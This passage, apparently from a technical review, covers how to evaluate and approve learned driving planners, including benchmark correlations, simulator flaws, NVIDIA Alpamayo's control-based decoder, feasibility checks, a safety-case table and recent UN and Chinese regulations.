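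*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes. The two scores ranked eight planners similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though with so few planners the true value could be as low as about 0.5. In a separate set of seven planners, distance from the human path, the older open-loop measure, had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores.

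SafeDrive had the clearest change of rank. It came third overall in NAVSIM, with the best collision score, but fifth on Bench2Drive. The cause of the drop is unresolved. Wang and colleagues attribute it to penalties for driving too slowly, but their own data fit that explanation poorly. The Bench2Drive protocol they used reports slow driving separately from the main score, and the two planners that overtook SafeDrive had made less progress in NAVSIM (82.3 for VADv2 and 81.8 for Hydra-NeXt, compared with 84.3 for SafeDrive).

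More worrying for an approver, NAVSIM's no-collision score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. All eight planners had no-collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, so that score hardly distinguishes them, and the closed-loop score also depends on much besides avoiding collisions.

Closed-loop tests can also miss problems. In *DriveTTO*'s HUGSIM runs, the simulation waits while the planner computes, so late plans are not penalised. On a road, a car at 20 m/s would travel 5 m during a delay of 0.25 s. According to *TerraTransfer++* (2026), HUGSIM also calculates comfort and time to collision from the planned path instead of the driven one, which could favour any method that smooths plans. When the paper scored the driven path instead, the order of the planners on the nuScenes scenes stayed the same, with ECO still first. A car that has stopped for good would meet comfort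 limits, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether limits carried over from other tests still measure the same thing in closed loop.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. This is a sensible minimum for comparing planners, but approving one for use also requires testing it with the real controller, real computing delays and enough independent scenes.

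### What NVIDIA's Alpamayo outputs

Alpamayo is NVIDIA's family of open driving models. Its decoder predicts controls, but its interface returns waypoints. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a flow-matching decoder that generates 64 pairs of acceleration a and curvature κ, where curvature is 1 divided by the turning radius. A simple vehicle model then computes the speed v and heading θ every 0.1 s:

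$$v'=v+0.1\,a,\qquad \theta'=\theta+0.1\,\kappa v+0.005\,\kappa a$$

The positions follow from these. NVIDIA chose this design because sensor noise in recorded positions made training on waypoints harder, and because the design performed better in closed-loop driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* model card describes the same arrangement. The card for the newer *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) also lists 64 waypoints as the output and describes the decoder only as a diffusion-based action decoder.

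When a planner generates controls, the car can't jump sideways and its speed always agrees with its position. *Alpamayo-R1* calls the resulting plans "dynamically feasible", but the motion equations don't limit them to what the tyres can do. Turning with a radius of 20 m at 20 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres manage on a dry road, yet the waypoints would form a smooth arc. A separate check on sideways acceleration (κv²) and acceleration along the path (a) catches this without a learned model.

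NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software runs Alpamayo on an end-to-end stack and pairs it with a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". NVIDIA describes the second stack as a parallel, classical one built on its Halos safety system. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that Halos combines Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". Separate perception addresses the shared-model problem if the two stacks don't fail in the same conditions. Neither product page gives the switching rule, the delay or the fallback manoeuvre, so an approver would have to ask for them.

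The Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first production car with DRIVE AV, offers Level 2++ driving, which a human has to supervise. The driver is therefore part of the fallback. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react at 20 m/s travels 30 m before starting to brake.

### What the safety rules ask for

Current rules for automated driving mostly require a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The rules have no separate category for infeasible plans.

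The United Nations adopted new rules on automated driving in June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need audited safety management throughout the system's life and must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and road testing and monitoring after deployment among the requirements. In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a representative of Japan who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark. The accompanying regulation on vehicle approval, No. 185, was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) circulated it, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) already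 governs approval of the driving systems in fully automated vehicles.

China's GB 44721-2026 becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027 for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which drive without constant human supervision, but it doesn't cover automated parking. It replaces a version that was only a recommendation, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide to the rules, adds that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and that inspectors review the manufacturer's safety file and run confirmation tests. In November 2026, China's automotive standards committee published non-binding draft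 guidance on testing end-to-end driving systems, and this guidance may address the problems of learned planners more directly.

Two older standards are also relevant. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system performs inadequately even though nothing in it is broken, as when a correctly running network produces an impossible plan. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address.

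Under rules like these, a rate of infeasible plans is evidence for a claim, and the claim also has to cover the checker, the fallback and the simulator. For a planner inside a runtime assurance system, the main claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible episodes are rare in the stated conditions | Clean runs, counted by independent scene and unused for tuning | Retraining, new sampling settings or new roads |
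| The checker reacts in time | Deliberately bad plans, with the delay measured up to the brakes | Perception shared with the planner |
| The fallback is safe wherever the rule can trigger it | Analysis of those states and braking tests on the worst permitted surface | Close traffic, or weaker brakes |
| The simulator predicts the real vehicle | Recorded commands replayed and compared with sensor logs | A different load, tyre or controller |

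### Approve, restrict or refuse

One view is that generative planners are fit for use once their plans pass a check. At a fork, a planner that averages the possible routes may steer between the lanes, but a diffusion planner can commit to one. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) gives this as a reason for using diffusion in its open driving model, which did well on six benchmarks with the same weights. Checks and repairs that take little compute also work on many faults. ECO, for example, removed nearly all motion-limit violations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports successful urban road tests with a 99 ms delay from sensors to plan.

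The opposing view is that guarantees have to come from outside the learned model. *PC-Diffuser* describes the lack of worst-case guarantees, despite good average performance, as a central barrier to safety-critical use. The sample sizes support this view, because nobody is likely to collect millions of independent hours for each new version of a network, but a verified checker and fallback can stay the same when the planner changes.

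The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an outside guarantee also depends on detecting the obstacle, and most perception today is learned. The decision in a particular case depends on whether a safe fallback exists from every state the system can reach. A warehouse robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops within 25 cm, plus 10 cm for each 0.1 s of delay before braking. If it has a separate sensor that reliably detects people, an approver can accept a planner with a fairly modest test record, because its mistakes mostly waste time.

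A car at 20 m/s in dense traffic may have no safe way to stop. Approval then depends on evidence about harm per hour, and a strong score on a few hundred scenes is far from enough. The approver can refuse, or restrict the car to speeds and roads where the fallback works. With the same brakes and a delay of 0.5 s, the car needs 13.3 m to stop from 10 m/s, compared with 43.3 m from 20 m/s.
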